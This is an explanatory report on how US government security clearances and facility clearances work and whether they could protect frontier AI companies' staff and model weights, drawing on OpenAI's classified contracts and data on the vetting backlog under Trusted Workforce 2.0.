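# Government Security Clearances for Frontier AI Company Staff and Facilities

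## How clearances work and why AI companies are being asked about them

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that it can trust a particular person with classified information, which officials have marked as harmful to national security if it gets out. Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers hold clearances, and so do many employees of private firms that build weapons, satellites and software for the state. Since 2025, officials, researchers and some of the companies themselves have proposed extending clearances, or checks modelled on them, to people who build the most capable AI models at firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, usually called frontier AI companies.

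A security clearance determines who may see the government's secrets, but most of what a frontier AI company has to protect is its own property, which the government has not classified. Whether clearances can also protect company secrets depends largely on how they work, and most of the proposals start from the American system.

### Levels, eligibility and access

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm its release could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues that the research organisation RAND published in June 2026, sets out the test for each level. A clearance is named after the highest level its holder may see, and that level also determines how deeply the government investigates them. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a federal fact sheet, describes a change from five tiers of investigation to three,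 which should make it easier for vetted people to move between agencies and will take several years.

| Clearance | Harm that a leak could reasonably cause | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | 3 | Moderate |
| Secret | Serious damage | 3 | Moderate |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | 5 | High |
| Top Secret with Sensitive Compartmented Information | Exceptionally grave damage | 5 | High |

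Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, is intelligence material, much of it about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. It is not a fourth level, but a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to access any compartment.

The agency chooses the tier based on how much damage someone in the position could do. The greater the possible damage, the deeper the investigation. The government also already runs national security investigations on people who will have no access to classified information, if their work could materially affect national security in some other way.

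Even a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything classified at that level. *Receive and Maintain Your National Security Eligibility*, a CDSE training brochure for new clearance holders, answers "No!" to the question of whether they can now see any classified information. Eligibility is the finding that a person can be trusted, while access is the opportunity to learn something classified. According to Walsh and colleagues, access requires that the person be eligible, that the sponsoring agency grant the clearance, and that the person have a need to know the specific information. The federal rules for contractors, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020; 32 CFR Part 117), also require a signed nondisclosure agreement. Under these rules, whoever holds the information decides whether someone else has a need to know it. An engineer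 with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites is therefore not entitled to read a Secret report about submarines.

Some people hold eligibility for years without getting access to any classified information, because agencies try to share each file only with people who need it for their work.

### From conditional offer to continuous vetting

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A sponsor must request it for them, either a government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance. A facility clearance is a separate government decision that allows a company, as a legal entity, to have classified information. Walsh and colleagues divide the process after the request into six steps, though people in less sensitive jobs skip some of them.

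The clearance process begins when an employer makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the candidate. The candidate then completes a detailed questionnaire about homes, past employers, foreign travel and close associates, and usually gives fingerprints, without which the investigation cannot start. Leaving out a fact can do the candidate more harm than the fact itself, because an omission or a false answer is a ground for refusal.

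The agency then checks the questionnaire against databases of identity, citizenship, credit and police records. At this third step, some agencies issue an interim clearance so that the candidate can begin work before the full investigation ends. They can withdraw it at any time. A candidate who does not get one may still receive the full clearance later.

The fourth step is the background investigation. An investigator checks the questionnaire against records, interviews people who know the candidate, and often interviews the candidate, mostly about gaps and discrepancies. The investigator reports the facts but does not decide the case.

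In the fifth step, an adjudicator, a trained official from outside the investigation, weighs the whole file against thirteen national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money. The adjudicator makes a judgement about risk, and agencies differ in how much risk they will accept, so one agency may reject a candidate whose history another would accept. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. Rejected candidates may have a right of appeal. For employees of defence contractors, the appeal goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, according to DCSA's *FAQS*.

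The last step, monitoring clearance holders, has no end date. Until recently the government reinvestigated them every five to ten years, which left long gaps between checks. It now enrols them in continuous vetting, an automated system that checks seven kinds of record, including criminal activity, foreign travel, credit and suspicious financial activity. Clearance holders still fill in a new questionnaire every five years, and they must report their own and their colleagues' worrying behaviour.

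Several agencies share this work. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the policies that investigators and adjudicators follow when deciding who is eligible for classified information. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets the policies for deciding whether someone is fit for federal work at all. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 per cent of the investigations. It also adjudicates for everyone connected with the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, including the staff of defence contractors. The sponsoring agency starts the process when it needs someone cleared, and it controls what that person sees once they are.

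### What a frontier AI company holds

Security specialists worry most about the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists training data, source code and new algorithmic techniques. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) adds unreleased models, which are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and the tests companies run on them. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, may give dangerous information to whoever runs it.

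Foreign states have already tried to get inside technology companies. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to help China. The thousands of stolen pages covered the design of Google's hardware and software for training advanced models. North Korean operatives have taken remote IT jobs in the United States under stolen identities. Gekker and colleagues conclude from these cases that ordinary background checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment, may not stop a capable state. This conclusion is reasonable for the North Korean scheme, in which employers failed to establish who the applicants were. The Google case supports it less directly, since it is unclear from the conviction whether a deeper check at hiring would have found anything.

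The engineer took trade secrets, which are legally distinct from classified information. Under the eCFR text of the manual, only officials whom the government has designated in writing may classify information. A company's weights therefore remain unclassified even if it stamps them "top secret" and locks them in a vault. They also aren't "controlled unclassified information", the government's label for sensitive material below the classified levels, because that label excludes what a private firm creates for itself and keeps on its own systems. AI companies that do secret work for agencies hold some classified material too, but most of what they hold is commercial property.

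### Four purposes

People who want clearances for AI staff have four different goals, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

The most familiar reason is classified contract work. An engineer who maintains a company's model on a military network that carries Secret information needs a Secret clearance, like any other contractor's engineer. Gekker and colleagues note that a company without cleared people cannot bid for such contracts. According to another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), Google already handles classified data, while newer AI firms may lack the infrastructure to do so.

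Clearances could also let companies receive classified warnings. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was recruiting inside an AI company, it could tell the company's head of security, provided that person held a clearance. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for faster clearances for people in the AI industry so that industry and government could exchange information securely. Mitch and colleagues note that a cleared recipient needs a secure room to read the warning and cannot pass it on to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to act on it. As an alternative, they describe the "tearline", a declassified extract that gives the signs of a threat but leaves out how the agency learned of it. Both approaches may be of limited use, since people they interviewed complained that what the government shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on.

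A third group of proposals addresses insider threat, the harm that someone with authorised access can do to the company's own secrets. A company might want the government to look into the debts and foreign contacts of the few engineers who can copy its model weights. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The government could give full clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could use parts of the clearance process, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing clearances. Mitch and colleagues cite the programmes through which the government already screens transport workers as a precedent outside the clearance system. Companies could also do much of the work themselves. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out five sensitivity levels for staff, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level, and calls this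 scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". It also says that companies may need the government's help to reach the protection it aims for. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

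The benefits of such vetting are less certain than its advocates' lists of threats suggest. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked adapted government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security measures, and outside the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues also warn that heavy personnel security can slow research and deter the talented people AI companies compete to hire.

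The remaining purpose is to limit who may do a kind of research. Reuters reported on 7 December 2026 (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post) that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The report relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be binding. A clearance ordinarily gives someone access to information the state already controls, but this rule would bar researchers without one from work they had been free to do. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

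The United States built its clearance system for classified contract work. The stated purpose of the eCFR rules is to protect classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop for it. A person has a "need to know" if they require the information for a classified contract or programme. According to DCSA, adjudicators assess whether a person is able and willing to safeguard classified information.

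Classified warnings fit the clearance system fairly well, because the information being protected is still a government secret. A small channel for sharing them with companies already exists. The rules, as published on FindLaw, let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide on clearances for certain people in the private sector, so that the department can share classified information about cyber threats with operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Approval under that programme is not a facility clearance, and other agencies need not accept it as one.

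Clearances are a poor fit for insider threat and research limits. An agency has no classified contract on which to base its sponsorship, and there is no classified information that anyone could show a need to know. Even if an official found an engineer eligible, the company would still decide whether the engineer could access its model weights. Citizenship is a further obstacle because AI companies recruit heavily abroad, and non-citizens can get only a limited access authorisation, for Confidential or Secret information that their regular duties require. The contractor rules also define "insider threat" more narrowly than the AI debate does. They define an "insider" as a contractor's cleared employee, and they count harm to the contractor's own information only so far as it affects the duty to protect classified material. An uncleared researcher who copied the weights of an unreleased commercial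 model would not be an insider under that definition.

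## OpenAI's classified work and the facility clearance route

OpenAI does classified work for the US government, which makes it a useful example of how a frontier AI company fits into the National Industrial Security Program, the US system for protecting classified information held by contractors. Much of the public evidence about this work comes from OpenAI's job advertisements, partly because the programme bars contractors from using their facility clearances for advertising or promotion but allows them to advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

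### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI has an industrial security team that supports its classified work. Its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist*, for a post in San Francisco or Washington, describes a role that involves requesting clearances and access for employees, keeping their records in government databases, arranging visits to classified sites and briefing people as they join or leave a programme. OpenAI wants someone who can manage a "high-volume operational queue", so a fair number of employees are probably going through the process, though the company gives no figure.

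The specialist must already have Top Secret eligibility and current access to SCI (compartmented intelligence material), and be able to pass any polygraph a customer requires. In *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, OpenAI asks for an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a full-scope polygraph, which covers personal conduct as well as espionage. The San Francisco listing for the same role, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, has the same clearance requirement without the polygraph. In both cities, the hire will help to build classified facilities, get them accredited and run an insider threat programme. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* describes a post leading security for the company's SCI work and its Special Access Programs, which are classified programmes with tighter access than their classification level normally requires.

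OpenAI also wants some of its engineers cleared. Its *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* advertises a job working alongside government customers, and a copy of the advertisement on the jobs site Simplify, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, requires an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access "or equivalent". OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* covers projects for intelligence agencies in which OpenAI researchers lead some of the technical work. All these jobs involve securing or delivering government work, so they are good evidence that OpenAI has a cleared workforce but weak evidence that it has cleared the people who train its commercial models.

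OpenAI's largest known classified commitment also involves cleared staff. On 27 February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models on the Defense Department's classified network. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it would deploy the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and keep "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop". It presented these measures as protection for three limits on use: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that OpenAI was also sending engineers to the Pentagon to help ensure the models' safety.

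Under this contract, OpenAI needs employees with clearances to notice if the Pentagon breaches the company's limits on using its models. Employees without clearances could not see what military users ask a model on a classified network or what it answers. Even cleared employees can see only what the government lets them see, so OpenAI's ability to check on the Pentagon depends partly on the Pentagon's cooperation.

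Other developers have disclosed less about their cleared staff. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the Pentagon has also agreed with xAI to run its Grok chatbot on the classified cloud. OpenAI compared its safeguards with those in Anthropic's earlier contract for classified work, which collapsed that same week. Google was already handling classified data, and is a much older and larger company than the other three.

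### Sponsorship and the nine conditions

Work of this kind requires a facility clearance for the company as well as clearances for individual staff. A sponsor, either a government agency or an already cleared contractor, can request the facility clearance as soon as the company needs to see classified information, even if the company is still bidding. A cleared defence contractor that wanted to build an AI model into a classified product could therefore sponsor the model's developer.

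The request depends on a DD 254, the contract security classification specification, which sets out the work's security requirements and the clearance level it needs. DCSA then approves the request, denies it or asks for more information, according to Fletcher's legal guide for growing companies, last reviewed in June 2026. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance* (2026), a guide for employers, cites a 2022 DCSA briefing on the main reasons for refusal. These include requests that show no genuine need for classified access, and requests tied to bids that involve no classified information before the contract is awarded.

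Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it assesses the company against nine conditions, which eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out. The company must:

1. need access to classified information for a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government, and that access must be consistent with US national security;
2. exist under the laws of the United States, a state, a US territory or a recognised tribe;
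3. be located in the United States or its territories;
4. have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business;
5. have three named officers who hold clearances and whom the government has not barred from its contracts;
6. be free of foreign ownership, control or influence serious enough to make a clearance inconsistent with the national interest;
7. have enough cleared employees to carry out the security rules;
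8. pose no unacceptable risk to national security;
9. meet any other requirements that law, policy or the responsible security agency sets for access.

An American AI company would easily meet the conditions on incorporation and location. The need for classified access is harder to meet because it depends on having a government customer. The agency also judges foreign influence and national security risk, so a company cannot be sure of a clearance even when its paperwork is in order.

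### Officers, investors and foreign influence

The three officers who must hold clearances are the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat program senior official. The last two must be US citizens and employees of the company. One person may hold more than one of these posts, according to Jones. If a company replaces its senior management official, its board can formally exclude the new official from classified information while the government investigates them, provided that a cleared employee takes over the security duties. The board can never exclude the other two officers in this way, so cleared people must always hold those posts.

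The government also looks at other "key management personnel", a category that includes major owners and anyone with direct or indirect power to influence the company's management. Jones points out that a silent investor with a veto on the board would qualify. DCSA decides whether each person must obtain a clearance or the company may exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person will not need or have classified information and can be effectively kept from it.

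DCSA either clears a parent company or has the subsidiary exclude it from access to classified information. A parent that needs a clearance must hold one at least as high as its subsidiary's. DCSA (2024) requires companies to document all of their ownership, and parent companies to submit their governing documents, lists of key managers with their citizenship, and share records.

Standard Form 328, the questionnaire on foreign interests, has only nine questions, but Fletcher warns that answering them accurately can take a long time and involve several departments. The government wants to know about foreign shareholders, foreign contracts and large debts to foreign lenders. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* defines a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the company's affairs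 in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract.

A company in this position can still get a clearance if it reduces the risk enough to satisfy the government. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the usual remedy is a security control agreement, which limits what the investor's director can see and do. Companies under foreign control need a special security agreement or a stricter proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens exercise the owner's voting rights. If a company under a special security agreement needs the most restricted information, such as Top Secret or SCI material, the government must consider further measures.

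### Deadlines and storage

A newly sponsored company has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its ownership records, a list of its key managers, Standard Form 328 and a security agreement with the government. By Day 45, key managers without a suitable clearance must submit their requests for investigation. Weekends and holidays count towards both deadlines. DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) allowed a further 14 days for fingerprints, but Jones reports that DCSA now wants those by Day 45 too.

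These deadlines apply to the company, and DCSA sets none for itself. DCSA reviews the documents and sends a representative to the company for an orientation meeting. It can then issue an interim facility clearance if the key managers have at least interim clearances and any foreign influence has been mitigated. It cannot issue a final clearance until every essential manager has one, so a delay in one manager's investigation can delay the company's clearance.

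DCSA publishes no average processing time. Fletcher estimates three to six months, plus another six to twelve if the company must negotiate measures against foreign influence. In its two-year plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting 90 per cent of packages within 14 days of receiving them, and to put any measures against foreign influence in place in 45 days on average. The plan relies on a new computer system that DCSA wants fully running by the end of fiscal 2027. Jones, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the system's facility clearance component is not due until fiscal 2028.

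DCSA must separately approve a cleared company's safeguards before the company can keep classified material on its premises. Many cleared companies never seek this approval, because their employees work at a customer's site. About 5,000 cleared facilities, 40 per cent of the total, hold nothing classified, according to the GAO figures in Jones.

An AI company could do much of its government work by sending cleared engineers to the customer and running its model on the government's network. OpenAI appears to want its own classified facilities as well, since it is recruiting people to help build and accredit them.

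### How many companies get through

GAO estimates in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA handles 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts, so DCSA's figures describe most of the system. Jones collected several of these figures from DCSA's December 2025 newsletter and fiscal 2027 budget request.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared facilities | More than 12,500 | GAO |
| Packages DCSA handles each year | 1,500 to 1,700 | DCSA newsletter, in Jones |
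| Packages returned as incomplete | 67% | DCSA newsletter, in Jones |
| Clearances issued, fiscal 2025 | 1,132 | DCSA budget, in Jones |
| Cases pending, fiscal 2025 | 247 | DCSA budget, in Jones |
| Facilities reviewed, of those due a review, fiscal 2025 | About 49% | DCSA budget, in Jones |
| Clearances invalidated, fiscal 2025 | 24 | DCSA budget, in Jones |
| Security violations on record, fiscal 2025 | 815 | GAO |

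DCSA returns most packages because of faulty paperwork. Companies often send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the firms that own them, or submit a list of key managers that does not match their governing documents. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) explains that the agency tells the company what is missing and sets a date for resubmission. Since March 2023, companies have had only one chance to correct a package before DCSA removes it from its queue, according to a law firm's alert, *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023). An AI company with several classes of shares and frequent funding rounds would have more opportunities than most to make such mistakes.

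The queue for facility clearances is short. DCSA (2019) reported issuing 1,200 clearances a year with an average of 800 cases in process. In fiscal 2025 it issued nearly as many, with 247 cases pending. The two case counts may not be strictly comparable, but the budget figures also show a fall, from 482 pending cases to 307 and then 247. DCSA could probably handle a few more AI companies, but finding a sponsor is the larger difficulty.

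DCSA's oversight is less thorough after it grants a clearance. Under Defense Department guidance, it should review facilities that hold classified material, or that are under measures against foreign influence, every 12 months, and most others every 18 months. In fiscal 2023 it was due to conduct 9,611 reviews and completed 3,618, or 38 per cent. By fiscal 2025 it was completing about half. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed, Jones reports. More than 99 per cent of the facilities DCSA rated that year were satisfactory or better, though this is little evidence about those it did not review.

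DCSA had 479 people and $163 million for industrial security in fiscal 2025. It spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting individuals over a similar period, and officials told GAO that they have little discretion to move that money to industrial security. Any plan to have DCSA inspect AI companies' commercial systems would need new inspectors as well as new rules.

### Why commercial weights stay outside

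DCSA would refuse to vet the engineers who can copy an AI company's model weights if the company had no classified contract. DCSA's handbook states that a requirement for background investigations "is not the same as a requirement to access classified information". A company does not qualify for a facility clearance just because it needs staff vetted for sensitive positions or entry to a building. According to Jones, DCSA also discontinues applications when it discovers that the contract calls only for background investigations.

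A classified contract would help only a little. The company could request clearances for the people who work on it, but the engineers who train and run its commercial models would still have no need for classified information. The required insider threat programme would cover only cleared employees. OpenAI can therefore have a well-run classified programme in Washington while most of its staff, and the weights of its commercial models, remain outside the government's system.

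A company may supply the same model to classified and commercial customers. The government then controls access to the copy on its classified network, but the company alone protects the copy on its commercial servers, so a thief would have good reason to target the commercial copy.

The rules also encourage companies to keep the cleared part of the business small. According to Fletcher, some create a subsidiary only for government work and exclude the parent company from classified information. Fields (2022), in *How to become a cleared facility*, a DCSA presentation for universities, suggested a separate legal entity as an alternative to clearing the whole institution. This helps protect government secrets because fewer people can reach them, but it doesn't help protect model weights held by the parent company.

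A facility clearance may still improve a company's security indirectly. OpenAI is recruiting people for its classified work who have experience of personnel security, accredited facilities and the industrial security rules, and it could apply their methods to its research staff. Its Washington advertisement mentions "sensitive R&D initiatives" alongside government projects, which may mean it plans to. But these measures would be voluntary, and a classified contract would give DCSA no authority to check them.

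### Applying the rules to an AI company's own secrets

Congress or the executive branch could extend the regime to unclassified weights, or classify the most dangerous models. The White House's June 2026 memorandum already provides a separate route, vetting for companies with no classified contract. Several features of AI companies would make the industrial security rules awkward to apply.

Frontier AI companies depend on outside investors. Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion. Fletcher advises that companies must list shareholders with 5 per cent or more in their ownership chain. At that valuation, a foreign fund could invest about $36 billion without reaching the threshold. DCSA would still learn of the stake, because it requires records of all ownership, and would ask about any board rights or vetoes attached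 to it.

The industrial security rules concern only whether a foreign investor could reach classified information or disrupt classified work, so an investor's director might attend a briefing on an unreleased model without breaking them. Export-controlled information is a partial exception, because companies under foreign influence must form a government security committee that, according to GAO, also protects that information. If the government put a model's weights under export control, the committee would have to protect those too.

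Ownership of AI companies also changes quickly. According to the *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) from ISOO, which oversees the programme, contractors have 30 days to report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence, and one speaker at the March 2026 meeting asked DCSA to allow more time. A company that raises money every few months would face this deadline often. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, after which their shareholders could change daily.

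Remote work would be a more immediate problem for employees. OpenAI's personnel security specialists normally spend three days a week in the office, and more if a classified programme requires it. Classified material has to stay in places the government has approved for storing it, which would not include an engineer's home. If the same rule applied to model weights, everyone who can copy them would have to work from approved sites.

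AI companies often rent the data centres in which they train and run their models. If the weights were classified, a cloud provider whose staff could reach them would need its own facility clearance, and so would its subcontractors. The AI company would also have to remove every copy from ordinary commercial servers. DCSA calls classified information on an unclassified system a data spill, the most common kind of violation it records, and an AI company that serves the public would commit one simply by running its product. According to its 2026 plan, DCSA is preparing to oversee classified computing that companies rent as a service. That could make renting easier for government work, but it would not help with a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users.

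DCSA can terminate a facility clearance when the company no longer needs access to classified information, after consulting the agencies the company works for. The company must then return or dispose of all its classified material. A lapse in federal funding can also interrupt clearance processing. During the lapse in autumn 2025, DCSA told contractors in *Voice of Industry* (2025) that it would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting "excepted activities", which continue when government funding lapses.

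That need can end suddenly, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides could not agree on contract terms. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American firm to be given that designation. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider. Anthropic promised to challenge the designation in court.

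Bloomberg Government did not report any complaint about how Anthropic protected classified information, or any loss of clearances. But a company dropped by every agency would soon have no need for classified access, and DCSA could end its facility clearance for that reason alone. If government vetting of the people who handle the company's weights had also depended on that clearance, a disagreement about surveillance and weapons could have ended the vetting too.

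## The clearance queue and Trusted Workforce 2.0, 2018 to 2026

An AI company that has found a sponsor must still wait for the government to clear its staff. In April 2018 about 725,000 background investigations were pending. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk federal programmes that year, and the officials responsible for vetting began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The queue has since shrunk by more than four-fifths, but a contractor's employee still waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

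### The size of the queue

Recent counts of DCSA's pending investigations come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Four senior officials lead the council, which runs the reform. The report uses the US federal fiscal year, which starts on 1 October, so the third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in June 2026.

| Date | Pending cases | Other published figure |
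|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 | |
| September 2024 | 259,000 | About 290,000, at the time |
| September 2025 | 162,000 | |
| December 2025 | 109,000 | 117,000, at the time |
| March 2026 | 101,000 | |
| June 2026 | 121,000 | More than 152,000, in a supplement |

The Performance Accountability Council revises its case counts without explaining why. In *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones compared two successive reports and found that the later one had lowered the count for every quarter that both covered, by between 8,000 and 32,000 cases. For the spring of 2026, the council published two different totals. The higher one is in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which also show that cases opened to follow up continuous vetting alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Leaving those cases out of the lower total would explain most of the gap,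 but the council does not say whether it did so.

The fall since 2018 is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because the count included reinvestigations of existing clearance holders until early 2022 and has covered only initial cases since. The excluded cases have averaged 10 per cent of the total since the change. Their share was probably higher in 2018, when the government still reinvestigated every clearance holder on a schedule.

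The size of the queue helps predict how long the next applicant will wait. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA's volume over the year to March 2026 was about 541,000 initial investigations for moderate- and high-risk positions, or roughly 1,480 a day. At that pace, 101,000 pending cases would take 68 days and 121,000 would take 82. This estimate is rough because the queue may include other kinds of case. DCSA had hoped to reduce the queue to about 80,000 cases by September 2026, but the alerts and new requests from the military and other agencies increased it.

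### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 changed

The largest change is the switch from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA estimates that continuous vetting now lets it learn of problem behaviour three years earlier, on average, for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. For every 100 people enrolled, the checks produce about 1.13 alerts a quarter that need action and that nobody had already reported, so a company with 1,000 cleared employees could expect around 45 a year.

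Someone has to review each alert, which offsets some of the work saved on reinvestigations. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Czyz (2026) reported about 30,000 alerts needing review per quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Contractors have complained that DCSA gives them no deadline for resolving an alert, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Some of these people are still working in trusted positions, but an open alert can stop them from moving to a new contract. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs its own reviews, reported an average of 13 days per alert, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

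The move from five tiers of investigation to three has only just begun. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency with approval to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until the end of fiscal 2027. The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire will replace three forms that the government has used for more than 30 years, but DCSA collected only about 300 completed questionnaires in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, starting with people who were updating their details. A better form could save some time by reducing rejected applications, which take an average of 12.5 days to correct. But only 2.9 per cent of applications were rejected that quarter, so the effect on the average wait would be small.

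Preliminary determinations have made more difference to new employees. An agency can let someone start work after a clean form, a fingerprint check and a few quick record searches, while the full investigation continues. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start before a final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate.

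Agencies can also use eVetting, a service that approves simple cases without a manual review. In 2025 it produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. By June 2026, 39 of the council's 68 target agencies had signed up. The rules the council describes cover moderate-risk cases, including Secret clearances, so eVetting does little for an engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance.

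DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that, according to an official, DCSA was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. Any time savings as large as the headline suggests must apply to particular steps, since the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days that spring. Over the next two years, DCSA also plans to make virtual interviews the default and keep a single file on each person for as long as the government vets them.

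### The NBIS computer system

Much of the reform depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, a year after breaches at OPM had exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people, and planned to finish in 2019. DCSA took over the project in 2020, missed its own deadlines, and stopped development in early 2024 to work out a new approach. It is now modernising the old systems instead of replacing them entirely, and it aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

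The department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, a little over half of it on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031. Czyz told Congress that GAO now considers this cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. DCSA has not identified a critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, in which a delay to any one task delays the whole project. It has also not analysed how likely it is to meet its dates. NBIS officials replied that they develop the software in short cycles and that a critical path would misrepresent how they work.

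GAO's argument is stronger, because a project with short development cycles still needs to know which delays matter most. The project's record also supports GAO. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the council postponed at least 46 per cent of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS. It has also moved the completion date for Trusted Workforce 2.0 from the end of fiscal 2026 to the end of fiscal 2028.

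DCSA was under acting leadership for part of this period. At a hearing in February 2026, several members of Congress called a permanent director vital to delivering NBIS, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). The department announced Joseph Tonon as permanent director in May.

The delays affect applicants because the council is relying on NBIS to automate more decisions and collect better data. A third of the 45 agencies GAO surveyed for a 2025 report said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

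### How long contractors' staff wait

DCSA reports waiting times for contractors' employees to NISPPAC, an industry advisory committee. The latest figures, apparently the newest made public as of early December 2026, give the average number of days for each stage.

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

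The reform's targets are 75 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones.

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation. Government-wide figures for the last quarter of fiscal 2025 showed the opposite, with 168 days for a high-risk investigation and 40 for its adjudication, but they cover different applicants and use a different method. DCSA has confirmed that the main delay has moved to adjudication. As it completed investigations faster, finished files piled up with the adjudicators. In March 2026 they had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level ones, according to the minutes from NISPPAC (2026). An official expected adjudication times to improve by the next quarter, but the newer figures do not show that the problem is solved.

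These averages cannot be set beside most of the older ones. In 2004 Congress established the practice of reporting the average for the fastest 90 per cent of cases, which leaves out the slowest tenth. The council switched to counting every case in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and DCSA changed its figures for industry too. The council gave the average investigation both ways for that quarter:

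| Position | Fastest 90% | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 67 days | 82 days |
| Moderate risk | 49 days | 57 days |

If high-risk investigations averaged 82 days overall and the fastest 90 per cent averaged 67, the slowest tenth averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1, or roughly 217 days. AI researchers who have lived abroad may be more likely than most to fall in that group, because investigators have more records to find and check.

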